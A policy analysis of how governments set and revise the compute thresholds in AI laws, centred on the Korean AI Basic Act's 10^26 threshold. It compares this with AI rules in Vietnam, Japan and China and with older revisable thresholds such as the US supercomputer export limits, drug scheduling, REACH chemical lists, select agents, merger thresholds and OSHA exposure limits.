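The ministry said its 10^26 figure reflected a US national security memorandum and noted that it was less strict than the European threshold, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Almost eight months earlier, President Trump had revoked the executive order that first set the figure, so by then no federal agency was responsible for updating it.

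Compute alone does not bring a system under the Korean duties. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by a Seoul law firm, gives three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- it applies cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights

The second and third conditions were in a draft ministerial notice until late in the process, according to the software industry group BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025). CCIA had asked the ministry to put all the criteria in the decree because companies could rely on them more there. Shin & Kim cite the decree's Article 24 for all three, so the ministry appears to have agreed. If so, changing any of them now takes a cabinet decision, whereas the minister could have changed a notice without one.

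The condition about cutting-edge technology partly updates itself. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 may be ordinary by 2029, and its developer could then argue that the duties no longer apply, even if the threshold has not changed. But the conditions only narrow the law's coverage. If the best model in the world is trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the duties will not apply to it until the government lowers the threshold. The European Commission could designate such a model, but the Korean decree has no equivalent for systems below the threshold.

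The government's authority to add any conditions is also debatable. Article 32 leaves the standard for cumulative compute to the decree and does not mention cutting-edge technology or fundamental rights. A court could find that the decree exempts systems the Act was meant to cover. However, such a case is unlikely because the companies with the clearest standing to sue benefit from the exemption.

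The added conditions make the duties harder to predict. A developer can count its own operations, but whether its technology is cutting-edge depends on what other developers have built, and its system's effect on fundamental rights depends on how people use it. The draft decree let companies ask the ministry to rule on whether their AI was high-impact, and the ministry had to answer within 30 days, or 60 in complex cases. BSA wanted a similar procedure for large systems, in which developers could submit test results to show that their models did not pose serious risks.

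### How many systems the threshold covers

In September 2025 the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard, but that it expected some to meet it soon. Epoch AI had by then estimated that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The ministry may have counted only models with confirmed figures, or it may have meant that no model met all the conditions it was planning.

Korea's law probably still covers few models. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, but they did so before Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. Korea's threshold therefore has the same weakness as the American ones, and the other two conditions can only reduce the number covered, since a system above the threshold must also meet both.

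### What consultation changed

The best documented change to the ministry's draft between September and November 2025 concerned labels on AI-generated content. The September text allowed a company to use a mark that only a machine could read. The November text also required a company using such a mark to tell people at least once, for example by a written or spoken message, that AI had made the content. BSA asked the ministry to restore the earlier version, arguing that the new one conflicted with the ministry's own draft guidelines.

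The threshold stayed at 10^26 throughout. BSA argued that it would soon fall behind the technology and that repeated updates would make investment hard to plan, especially for small firms. CCIA saw the same problem but proposed that the minister periodically review the number, consulting industry experts, and revise it if necessary. The proposal set no interval, so the duty would have been weaker than the yearly updates in California's vetoed SB 1047.

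Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that some critics found the decree too lax, calling it "effectively unregulated", while others found it too strict and feared for Korea's competitiveness. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted two days after comments closed. That left very little time to weigh the responses to a 40-day consultation, although the ministry had been hearing from industry since September.

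### The grace period

The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later. In September 2025 it planned to keep investigating companies and ordering corrections during that time. But Shin & Kim report that by February 2026 it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations.

BSA wanted the government to suspend the duties themselves. A company that fails to meet them during the grace period is still breaking the law, and may have to hand over documents or let inspectors in. The ministry had already said that the grace period would have practically the same effect as a suspension. That became a fair description for most companies once the ministry also restricted investigations.

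Because of the grace period, the threshold had little practical effect in its first year, and the ministry will have little enforcement experience to draw on if it reviews the threshold in 2027.

### The amendment of July 2026

The National Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, more than three weeks before it took effect. Some of the changes needed a new decree, and the ministry published a draft on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a client note in Korean. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports the government's approval on 14 July, and the new text took effect a week later.

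The revision was about promoting AI. It set out which AI products public bodies should consider first when they buy, who could get help with the cost of AI services, and how universities and companies could found AI research institutes. It also widened the definition of people who are vulnerable in the AI era to include job seekers, farmers and women returning to work. None of the main changes concerned the compute threshold.

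Leaving the 10^26 threshold unchanged was reasonable, because it was only four months old when the draft appeared and the fines had not begun. Still, this was a convenient time to reconsider it, since the ministry was already revising the decree and the cabinet was going to vote on it. The Korean procedure can be quick, as this revision took 61 days from the published draft to the new rules.

### Vietnam

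Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI.

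Providers classify their own systems, but the prime minister issues the list of high-risk systems and decides which of them need outside certification before use. The government sets the detailed criteria and procedures by decree. As in Korea, parliament has fixed the broad classes and left much of their content to the executive.

An advantage of a list of uses over a compute threshold is that it applies no matter how efficient a model is. If the list names AI for diagnosing patients, it covers small models as well as large ones. But officials have to think of each use, while a compute threshold can cover a general-purpose model before anyone knows how people will use it.

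The law's start date was less than three months after the vote, so officials had little time to write the secondary rules that companies' duties depend on. To ease the time pressure, the law gave systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance.

In June 2025, Vietnam's parliament passed a Law on Digital Technology Industry with a chapter on AI. Six months later, about three weeks before that law was due to take effect, it passed the new AI law to replace that chapter. Statutes can change quickly where the government and the legislature work closely together, as they do in Vietnam's one-party system, so companies there cannot treat a statutory definition as more stable than one in a decree.

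### Japan and China

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold, risk classes or fines. It requires companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. The details are in guidelines and in a basic plan that the cabinet approved in December 2025.

Two Japanese ministries published AI guidelines for business in April 2024 and revised them in November 2024 and March 2025. No government has revised a compute threshold in force that many times. But the guidelines are easier to revise because they are voluntary, which gives companies little reason to fight a new version. A government that wanted to force a developer to test a dangerous model would need a binding law.

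China makes most of its binding AI rules through central government departments rather than its legislature. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published draft measures that covered developing generative AI as well as offering it to the public. The final version, issued with six other departments in July, exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It took effect on 15 August.

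Officials make more detailed changes through technical standards, whose figures they can revise without amending the measures. In February 2024 a national standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI services. They require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and prohibit using any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. A national standard on the same subject followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

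When Chinese regulators use a numerical threshold to decide who is covered, they tend to count users. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed security assessments for AI services that imitate human personalities once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A user threshold does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but it cannot cover a dangerous model before its release.

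### Whether decrees adapt faster

The table compares how long rules take to go from a published draft to taking effect. It includes California's SB 53 as an example of a fast statute.

| Measure | Draft published | In force | Time | Effect on a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, first decree | 8 September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 4½ months | Set it at 10^26 |
| Korea, amended decree | 21 May 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 2 months | None |
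| China, generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months | None exists |
| California, SB 53 | 8 July 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Almost 6 months | Set it at 10^26 |

The decrees were only slightly faster. The first Korean decree also took nearly eight months to draft before anyone outside government saw the full text. Changing a single number should take far less drafting, so the amended decree is a better guide to how long such a change would take. The larger advantage of a decree is that the cabinet can act at any time, while a Californian bill has to fit the legislative calendar and can fail at several votes.

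Korea has not yet used this advantage for the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls only 1.2-fold during a two-month procedure. At that rate, it falls about fourfold in the 15 months from the first Korean draft to December 2026. Almost all the delay comes before anyone proposes a change, and a faster procedure does not shorten that period.

A fixed review date would help more. The Korean government could keep its quick procedure and commit to publishing a decision on the threshold every year, with its reasons. This would take little effort, and it would expose the ministry to criticism if it kept a threshold that no longer covered the leading models.

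### Parliamentary control and certainty

Article 32 of the Korean Act sets no range for the compute threshold. The government could choose 10^24 floating-point operations and regulate far more systems, or 10^28 and regulate none. Korea's constitution allows parliament to delegate only matters with a defined scope, and the Constitutional Court asks whether people could have predicted the outline of a decree from the statute. The Court is more lenient about fast-changing technical subjects, so it would probably uphold the delegation. Upper and lower limits in the Act would make the delegation easier to defend.

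Companies lose some certainty as well. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that the Act had been public for more than a year but gave little detail about what the duties involved or which companies they applied to. BSA complained that firms would have less than a month between the end of the consultation and the law taking effect. This was a serious objection for most firms, which had to redesign labels and notices while the rules were still changing.

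It was less serious for the developers of the largest systems. They had known the threshold since September 2025, and CCIA conceded that the duties above it were "not onerous" and matched what the industry already did voluntarily. The Act also caps administrative fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for any company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A lower threshold would add little burden for such companies, so the government has less reason to fear unsettling them than legislators would have if the threshold triggered licensing or heavy penalties.

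## How the United States revised its supercomputer export threshold

The compute thresholds in AI laws are too new to show how well governments revise them, but the United States has a longer record with computer exports. From the early 1990s it required licences to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, whose armed forces could use them to design weapons. Presidents raised the threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002, by a factor of almost a thousand in total, and in 2006 officials replaced the measure of computer performance it was based on.

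### The limits from 1992 to 2002

The limit was a speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from a computer's design. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers faster than 195 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a 2006 report for Congress). The Intel 386, a common personal computer chip at the time, ran at about 6 MTOPS (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

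The Commerce Department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. It required no licences for exports to close allies in tier 1 and banned almost all exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. The table shows the limits for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

| Date | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Commercial machines (MTOPS) |
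|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | By October 1999: one Motorola chip 2,469; eight Intel processors 8,983 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military (from January 2000), 12,300 civilian | Expected by July 2000: four Intel processors 6,250; eight 12,251 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Fastest mass-market chip in August 2000: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Expected in early 2001: eight processors 26,000 |
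| January 2001 | 85,000 | Expected by late 2000: one chip 6,100; four about 24,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Intel Itanium chip 6,500; 32 about 190,000 |

The speeds in the first two rows come from *Export Controls* (1999), and those in the next three come from *Export Controls* (2000). Both reports are by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

Officials usually set the limit just above the performance of the machines they expected to become common, but they left the 1996 limits in place too long. By October 1999, a computer with a single Motorola chip exceeded the military limit, which was still 2,000 MTOPS.

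Officials could also miss a number elsewhere in the regulations when they revised the threshold. One provision exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from the requirement to notify Congress before licensing sales to military and police buyers in countries that supported terrorism. By 1998 the controls on such computers started at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed it in 2006, conceding that it had been "repeatedly overlooked" in earlier revisions.

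### The president's report and the waiting period

Until 1997 the president could change the export threshold without reporting to Congress. That year Congress considered tighter rules after American computers reached Russia and China, possibly for nuclear weapons work, as Diamond reported in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. Russia had installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre, and a Chinese military research institute had acquired one made by Sun Microsystems.

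The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but first had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover three subjects:

- whether other countries sold comparable computers
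- all potential military uses of the computers
- how those uses would affect US national security

Congress did not have to approve the change, but the wait gave it time to pass a law against one.

At first, the wait did not delay changes to the licensing limit. On 30 August 2000 President Clinton raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, effective immediately, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the new limit to the regulations six weeks later. Exporters still had to notify Commerce of sales above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001.

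In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the earlier wait as 120 days, but they probably confused it with the notice required for moving a country out of tier 3.

Shortening the wait from 180 days to 60 made little difference. The limit roughly doubled every year from 1992 to 2002. At that rate, an unchanged limit would fall behind by a factor of 1.4 in 180 days and 1.1 in 60 days, compared with about 11 over the three and a half years between the 1996 and 1999 revisions.

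### Why MTOPS failed

A computer's MTOPS rating depended mainly on the clock rate of its processors. It did not measure how quickly the processors could fetch data from memory or exchange it with each other. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics concluded that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

Clustering, or linking many cheap computers to work on one problem, was a bigger difficulty because the controls applied to each machine separately. A buyer could order 40 computers of 2,000 MTOPS each and link them into a system with a nominal speed of 80,000 MTOPS. The real speed would be lower because processors lose time exchanging results. Even so, Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Clinton set the following year.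 Clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers.

Officials disagreed about how badly clustering weakened the controls. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match stand-alone high-performance machines, and some military problems cannot be split into parts that run side by side. The State Department replied that clusters could handle the vast majority of applications. If both were right, the machines still worth controlling were those built for the problems clusters could not handle, and MTOPS did not distinguish these machines well from ordinary computers.

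*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford, concluded that some computer exports were impossible to control effectively. Officials kept MTOPS for another decade, partly because Congress had written it into the 1998 act. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that only a new statute could replace it. Clinton had called for an end to the controls in January 2001, but the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003.

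Another reason is that every alternative had flaws. GAO listed several in 2000:

- Counting processors would be simple, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.
- Manufacturers could design their computers around a benchmark test.
- Tying the limit to sales of mass-produced chips would keep it current, but would have no connection to national security.
- Requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to join the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest, would also update the limit automatically.

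The last option would have run into clustering too. By November 2005, 360 of the computers on the Top 500 list were clusters.

### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). In simplified form, it is:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once. S is the peak speed of its other processors. Both are in trillions of operations per second on 64-bit numbers, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The old formula also counted simpler operations that chips use for multimedia, so it could overstate a computer's scientific performance by a factor of two.

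The new limit was 0.75 WT. A vector computer therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion. Officials expected the best chips of late 2007 to score about 0.04 WT each, so a buyer would need about 20 of them to exceed the limit.

APP did not prevent clustering, but officials had largely given up on controlling ordinary computers and were concentrating on specialised ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications to fall by about 90 percent, but there were already so few that this meant only six fewer in six months.

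The president reported the change to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April, apparently without the new statute that Commerce had considered necessary. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the new limit, but the president did not report the increase to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

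### GAO's criticisms

GAO repeatedly criticized the government's justification. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO concluded that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that the computers' export could not be controlled. In 1999, GAO found that the president's report did not assess the effect on national security and used key terms it did not define to justify the new limits.

The August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase had just freed for civilian buyers.

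When it raised the limit in 2002, the government predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 percent of the Defense Department's needs. An Energy Department study had concluded in April 2001 that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, yet the limit was already 85,000. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and on what they could control, not on military uses.

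Criticism continued after the change of measure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of how officials chose 0.75 WT. The new limit removed the license requirement for 28 of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed, with extensive conditions, since 2002. The Defense Department responded that listing every military use was impractical and that many of the 29 were becoming obsolete. GAO pointed out that a computer too old for the US government could still be useful to another country's military.

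GAO's objections about clustering and about the official justifications were in tension. If buyers could build a 70,000 MTOPS cluster anyway, a careful study of what they could do with a 28,000 MTOPS computer would not have made the limit effective, though it would at least have shown Congress what the country was giving up. But GAO could only advise, and the increases went ahead.

### Industry pressure

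Computer companies wanted to sell to China and warned that foreign rivals would take the market if the limit stayed low. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, wrote to the government asking it to raise the limit. Officials from Commerce and Defense confirmed to GAO that this letter had prompted the 2002 increase. Commerce did not formally study what foreign companies were selling. Its officials said this was because the industry had already made its case informally.

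The commercial danger was less immediate than the companies suggested. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. The Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for such computers that year and approved 15.

Pressure came from most Wassenaar members as well as from industry. These members wanted to remove computers from the control list altogether, and Commerce said their proposal had also prompted its review.

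### What raising the limit achieved

Raising the limit reduced the number of ordinary computers that needed an export licence. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits many would have needed a licence to be sold to a Chinese office.

An MTOPS limit low enough to cover the parts used to build clusters would also have covered ordinary personal computers, and any higher limit left clusters uncontrolled. When a measure no longer tracks the risk, changing the limit can therefore still help, but only by freeing harmless products from control.

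AI legislators have somewhat more room to adjust, because a lower training threshold would at least cover some efficient models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that compute thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. MTOPS, however, failed mostly because clusters were cheap. American universities built them too, even though they had no export limit to avoid.

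### Why the limit only went up

All seven revisions raised the limit, but this is weak evidence of commercial pressure because ordinary computers were getting faster, and even a government with no interest in sales would have had to raise it. The 2002 increase is better evidence, since officials relied on an industry forecast that proved wrong and raised the limit before computers that fast were widely available.

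Congress tightened the controls once, by requiring notification above 2,000 MTOPS even for civilian buyers, who had previously needed no licence up to 7,000 MTOPS. That change took a scandal and a new statute, whereas a single letter from industry helped to start an increase in the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar imbalance in law, because it would allow its threshold to be raised but not lowered without new legislation.

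### Where the comparison with AI fails

The export limit applied to the speed of a machine for sale, while an AI threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model. Clustering therefore does not help a developer avoid an AI threshold. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^26 whether it uses one supercomputer or 10,000 small machines. Distillation and inference scaling are closer equivalents of clustering, because they let a developer get similar capabilities from a model trained with fewer operations.

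Export controls, including the 2025 rule on model weights, lose much of their purpose when buyers can get the same product elsewhere. Testing and reporting duties do not, so wide availability was a better argument for raising the MTOPS limit than it would be for raising an AI threshold that triggers those duties.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse in export control. Lowering the limit would not have brought back computers already in China, whereas lowering an AI threshold can impose duties on a developer that still controls its model. AI regulators have less reason to avoid lowering a threshold, but they have less public information. GAO could check the government's forecast by asking ten manufacturers what they were selling, while AI developers often keep their training compute secret.

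## How drug, chemical and pathogen lists and indexed sums are kept current

Many older laws depend on numbers and lists that go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Newsom commissioned after his veto, describes thresholds as a standard tool in nearly every field of policy and their use for AI as still new. Officials often revised the threshold for supercomputer exports, but it was based on a poor measure. The five arrangements below use more dependable measures, so how well they have worked depends more on procedure, including who has to act, by when, and what happens if nobody does.

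| Arrangement | Legal basis | Trigger | Who decides | Typical time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary drug listing | Controlled Substances Act | Imminent hazard to public safety | Drug Enforcement Administration | About two months | Frequent use; one listing needed ten extensions |
| EU candidate list of chemicals | REACH regulation | Proposal by a member state or the EU agency | Committee of member states | About five months | 253 entries by February 2026 |
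| US select agent list | 2002 bioterrorism act | Compulsory review every two years | Health and agriculture departments | About five years for the latest review | Additions and removals, often late |
| US merger thresholds | Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | New economic statistics | Nobody; a formula applies | About a month | A revision every year since 2005 |
| US workplace exposure limits | Occupational Safety and Health Act | The agency's own choice | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Nearly eight years | Most limits unchanged since 1971 |

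### Temporary drug listings

Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) adds a drug, the health department normally evaluates it and the public can comment. But the DEA can list a substance for two years without the full procedure when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" (Federal Register, 2017). It must still give 30 days' notice, but it has to consider only three of the usual eight factors.

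The listing lapses unless DEA makes it permanent through the normal procedure. DEA can extend it by up to a year, but only while that procedure is under way, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Temporary scheduling*. Congress originally allowed a one-year listing with a six-month extension and lengthened both periods in 2012, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

On 1 July 2026, DEA (2026) announced that it would list 7-OH, an opioid-like compound found in the kratom plant, above a specified threshold, along with three related substances. Eight weeks later it had an order ready for those three, to run until 26 August 2028 (DEA, 2026). DEA had found no consumer sales of one of them, MGM-16, but a vendor had advertised it. Drug Policy Facts' *DEA Announces Its Intent to Place 7-OH and Three Related Substances* quotes DEA as saying that leaving MGM-16 out would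 "create a regulatory loophole that manufacturers are already poised to exploit".

On 14 October, DEA posted new notices for the same four substances. It proposed a threshold for one of them, which the August order had covered in any amount.

The procedure suits individual substances, and DEA can list several together. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) covers seven nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids. Listing a whole class is harder. In February 2018 DEA temporarily listed all fentanyl-related substances, which it defined by chemical structure so that manufacturers could not avoid the listing by slightly altering a molecule. DEA never sought to make the listing permanent, probably because the class could include thousands of chemicals whose effects are mostly unknown, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* suggests.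 Congress extended the listing ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, and made it permanent by statute in July 2025.

An AI law could borrow the quick start, the lighter initial burden of proof and the automatic expiry. But a class of AI models would resemble the fentanyl class more than a single drug, because new members would keep appearing and most would be untested. If the agency could not confirm the listing before it expired, the legislature would have to act to keep it in force.

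### The EU's two chemical lists

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has a candidate list with light duties and an authorisation list with heavy ones. A member state, or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) at the Commission's request, can propose a substance for the candidate list by submitting evidence that, for example, it causes cancer. ECHA invites comments, and a committee of member states then decides. If the committee is not unanimous, the Commission decides.

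Duties start as soon as a substance joins the candidate list. According to Bureau Veritas' *Three New SVHC under REACH*, suppliers must provide information about any article that contains more than 0.1% of the substance, and notify ECHA if the total exceeds one tonne a year. The Commission can later add the substance to the authorisation list. Safic-Alcan, a chemicals distributor, explains that companies must then stop using it by a "sunset date" unless the Commission has authorised their specific use for a limited time.

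The candidate list started with 15 entries in 2008. It had 247 in January 2025, according to Bureau Veritas' *ECHA Adds Five Hazardous Chemicals to the Candidate List* (2025), and 253 in February 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* (2026) notes that some entries cover groups of chemicals, so the number of substances is higher. The authorisation list grows much more slowly and had 59 entries after a 2022 amendment.

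One of the February additions was n-hexane, a solvent that can damage nerves. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) records that n-hexane was added under Article 57(f), a catch-all for substances of equivalent concern to those in the named categories. A similar clause in an AI law would let a regulator respond to a danger that legislators did not foresee.

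The two stages are also worth copying. A regulator could place a model on a first list on moderate evidence, because listing would only create a duty to report, and require stronger evidence before imposing tests or restrictions. The European Commission's power to designate individual AI models has only one stage, and the full duties apply from the start.

The way REACH identifies what it regulates would work poorly for AI models. n-Hexane has a registry number and its molecule doesn't change, but a developer can change a model's weights without changing its name, and will often replace the model within months. The model might no longer be on sale by the end of a five-month listing procedure.

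### A compulsory review of dangerous pathogens

American laboratories must register with the government before they handle "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. A 2002 law requires the government to review and republish the list of select agents every two years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is responsible for threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) for threats to animals and plants.

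Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists this programme among its precedents, and *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes government registers of AI models, cites the programme's registration form. A register records who has something dangerous, but its coverage depends on keeping the list of what must be registered current.

The reviews have both added agents to the list and removed them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added three viruses, including the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and removed other agents. In December 2024 the two agencies removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. APHIS (2024) expected this to speed up research on vaccines and diagnostics.

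The biennial reviews rarely finish on time. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2012) reports the results of only the third review, ten years after the Act. APHIS's 2024 document of the same title gives a 2019 docket number for the review that ended in 2024. CDC opened its docket in 2020 but did not propose changes until January 2024, in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024).

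APHIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had "initiated" the review within two years of completing the last one. On that reading, the Act sets a deadline for starting a review but not for finishing it. A review can also leave the list unchanged. In January 2017 APHIS decided not to finalise the changes it had proposed, according to Mondaq's *APHIS Reviews Select Agent and Toxin List*.

A review clause for an AI threshold should therefore set a deadline for the decision itself. The FRONTIER Act bill does this, but only for decisions on whether to raise its thresholds. Its two-year interval is also long for AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) recommends a review at least every year. A pathogen is usually about as dangerous five years later, so a late review does limited harm, but a compute threshold would be far out of date by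 then.

### Merger thresholds that follow the economy

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the US government before completing mergers above a certain size. Congress set the main threshold at $15 million in 1976 and did not change it until 2000, when it chose $50 million and required yearly adjustments from 2005. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes these adjustments using gross national product (GNP), the total output of a country's residents and businesses:

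new threshold = $50 million × (latest GNP / GNP in the base year)

This gave a threshold of $126.4 million for 2025 and $133.9 million for 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The FTC published the new figures on 16 January, and they took effect a month later (FTC, 2026). The FTC calculates the figures but has no discretion over them. The same index has raised a threshold in the rules on directors who serve on competitors' boards from $10 million in 1990 to $54.4 million, according to another FTC notice (2026).

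The formula can also lower the thresholds. Foley's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million* (2026) notes that they usually rise except in recessions. The main threshold fell from $94 million to $92 million in 2021.

AI laws could index sums of money to inflation. California could keep the real value of its $500 million revenue threshold by adding one sentence to the statute.

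Compute thresholds are much harder to index. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says that a regulator can revise a fixed threshold, or the law can specify one that moves by rule. The second approach needs a reliable index. Government statisticians publish GNP for other purposes, and no merging company can noticeably influence it. Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable official figure, and developers hold much of the data needed to calculate one.

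Errors in a compute index would also be far larger than errors in a GNP index. If statisticians overstated GNP growth by one percentage point a year, a merger threshold indexed to GNP would be about 10% too high after ten years. Estimates of AI efficiency gains differ so much that a compute threshold indexed to them could be many times too high within two years.

Even a perfect index only preserves the threshold lawmakers first chose, whether or not it was the right one. In 2021 the FTC reported that five large technology companies had made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report, most of them below the indexed size threshold Congress had set.

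### Why workplace limits stayed at their 1971 levels

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits the amount of hazardous chemicals in workplace air. In 1971 it adopted more than 400 limits at once, using a temporary power to turn existing standards into law without the usual procedure. Most came from a 1968 list published by an association of industrial hygienists. OSHA now calls many of its limits "outdated and inadequate", but since 1970 it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances.

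OSHA has always had the power to revise the limits, but court decisions made that power hard to use. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected a tenfold cut in the limit for benzene because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a "significant risk" at the old level. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that the agency must also show that employers have the technology to comply and that the cost will not threaten their industry.

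In 1989 OSHA tried to update its limits in a single rule. It lowered 212 limits and added 164 after reviewing more than 2,000 studies and surveying 5,700 firms. Industry groups and unions challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 an appeals court struck down all of them. It found that OSHA had not adequately shown the risk from each substance or the feasibility of each limit in the affected industries.

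OSHA tried again in 1995 with a smaller group of 60 substances, which it narrowed to 20 and then seven. After several years of research, it decided not to propose any new limits. Exposure to some of the seven had already fallen, and OSHA would have needed too many staff to complete the analysis for the others.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010 took 93 months on average. The nine with a timetable set by Congress or a court were faster, averaging 55 months.

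OSHA's emergency power did not solve the problem. An emergency standard takes effect immediately, but OSHA has only six months to replace it with a permanent one. Of the nine emergency standards OSHA issued up to 1983, courts suspended or overturned five at least in part. In the last of these cases, OSHA estimated that six months of a stricter asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA issued no more until 2021, when the Supreme Court blocked one of its two COVID-19 standards. DEA has two years, a much more realistic period for gathering evidence, and the Controlled Substances Act bars courts from reviewing its temporary orders.

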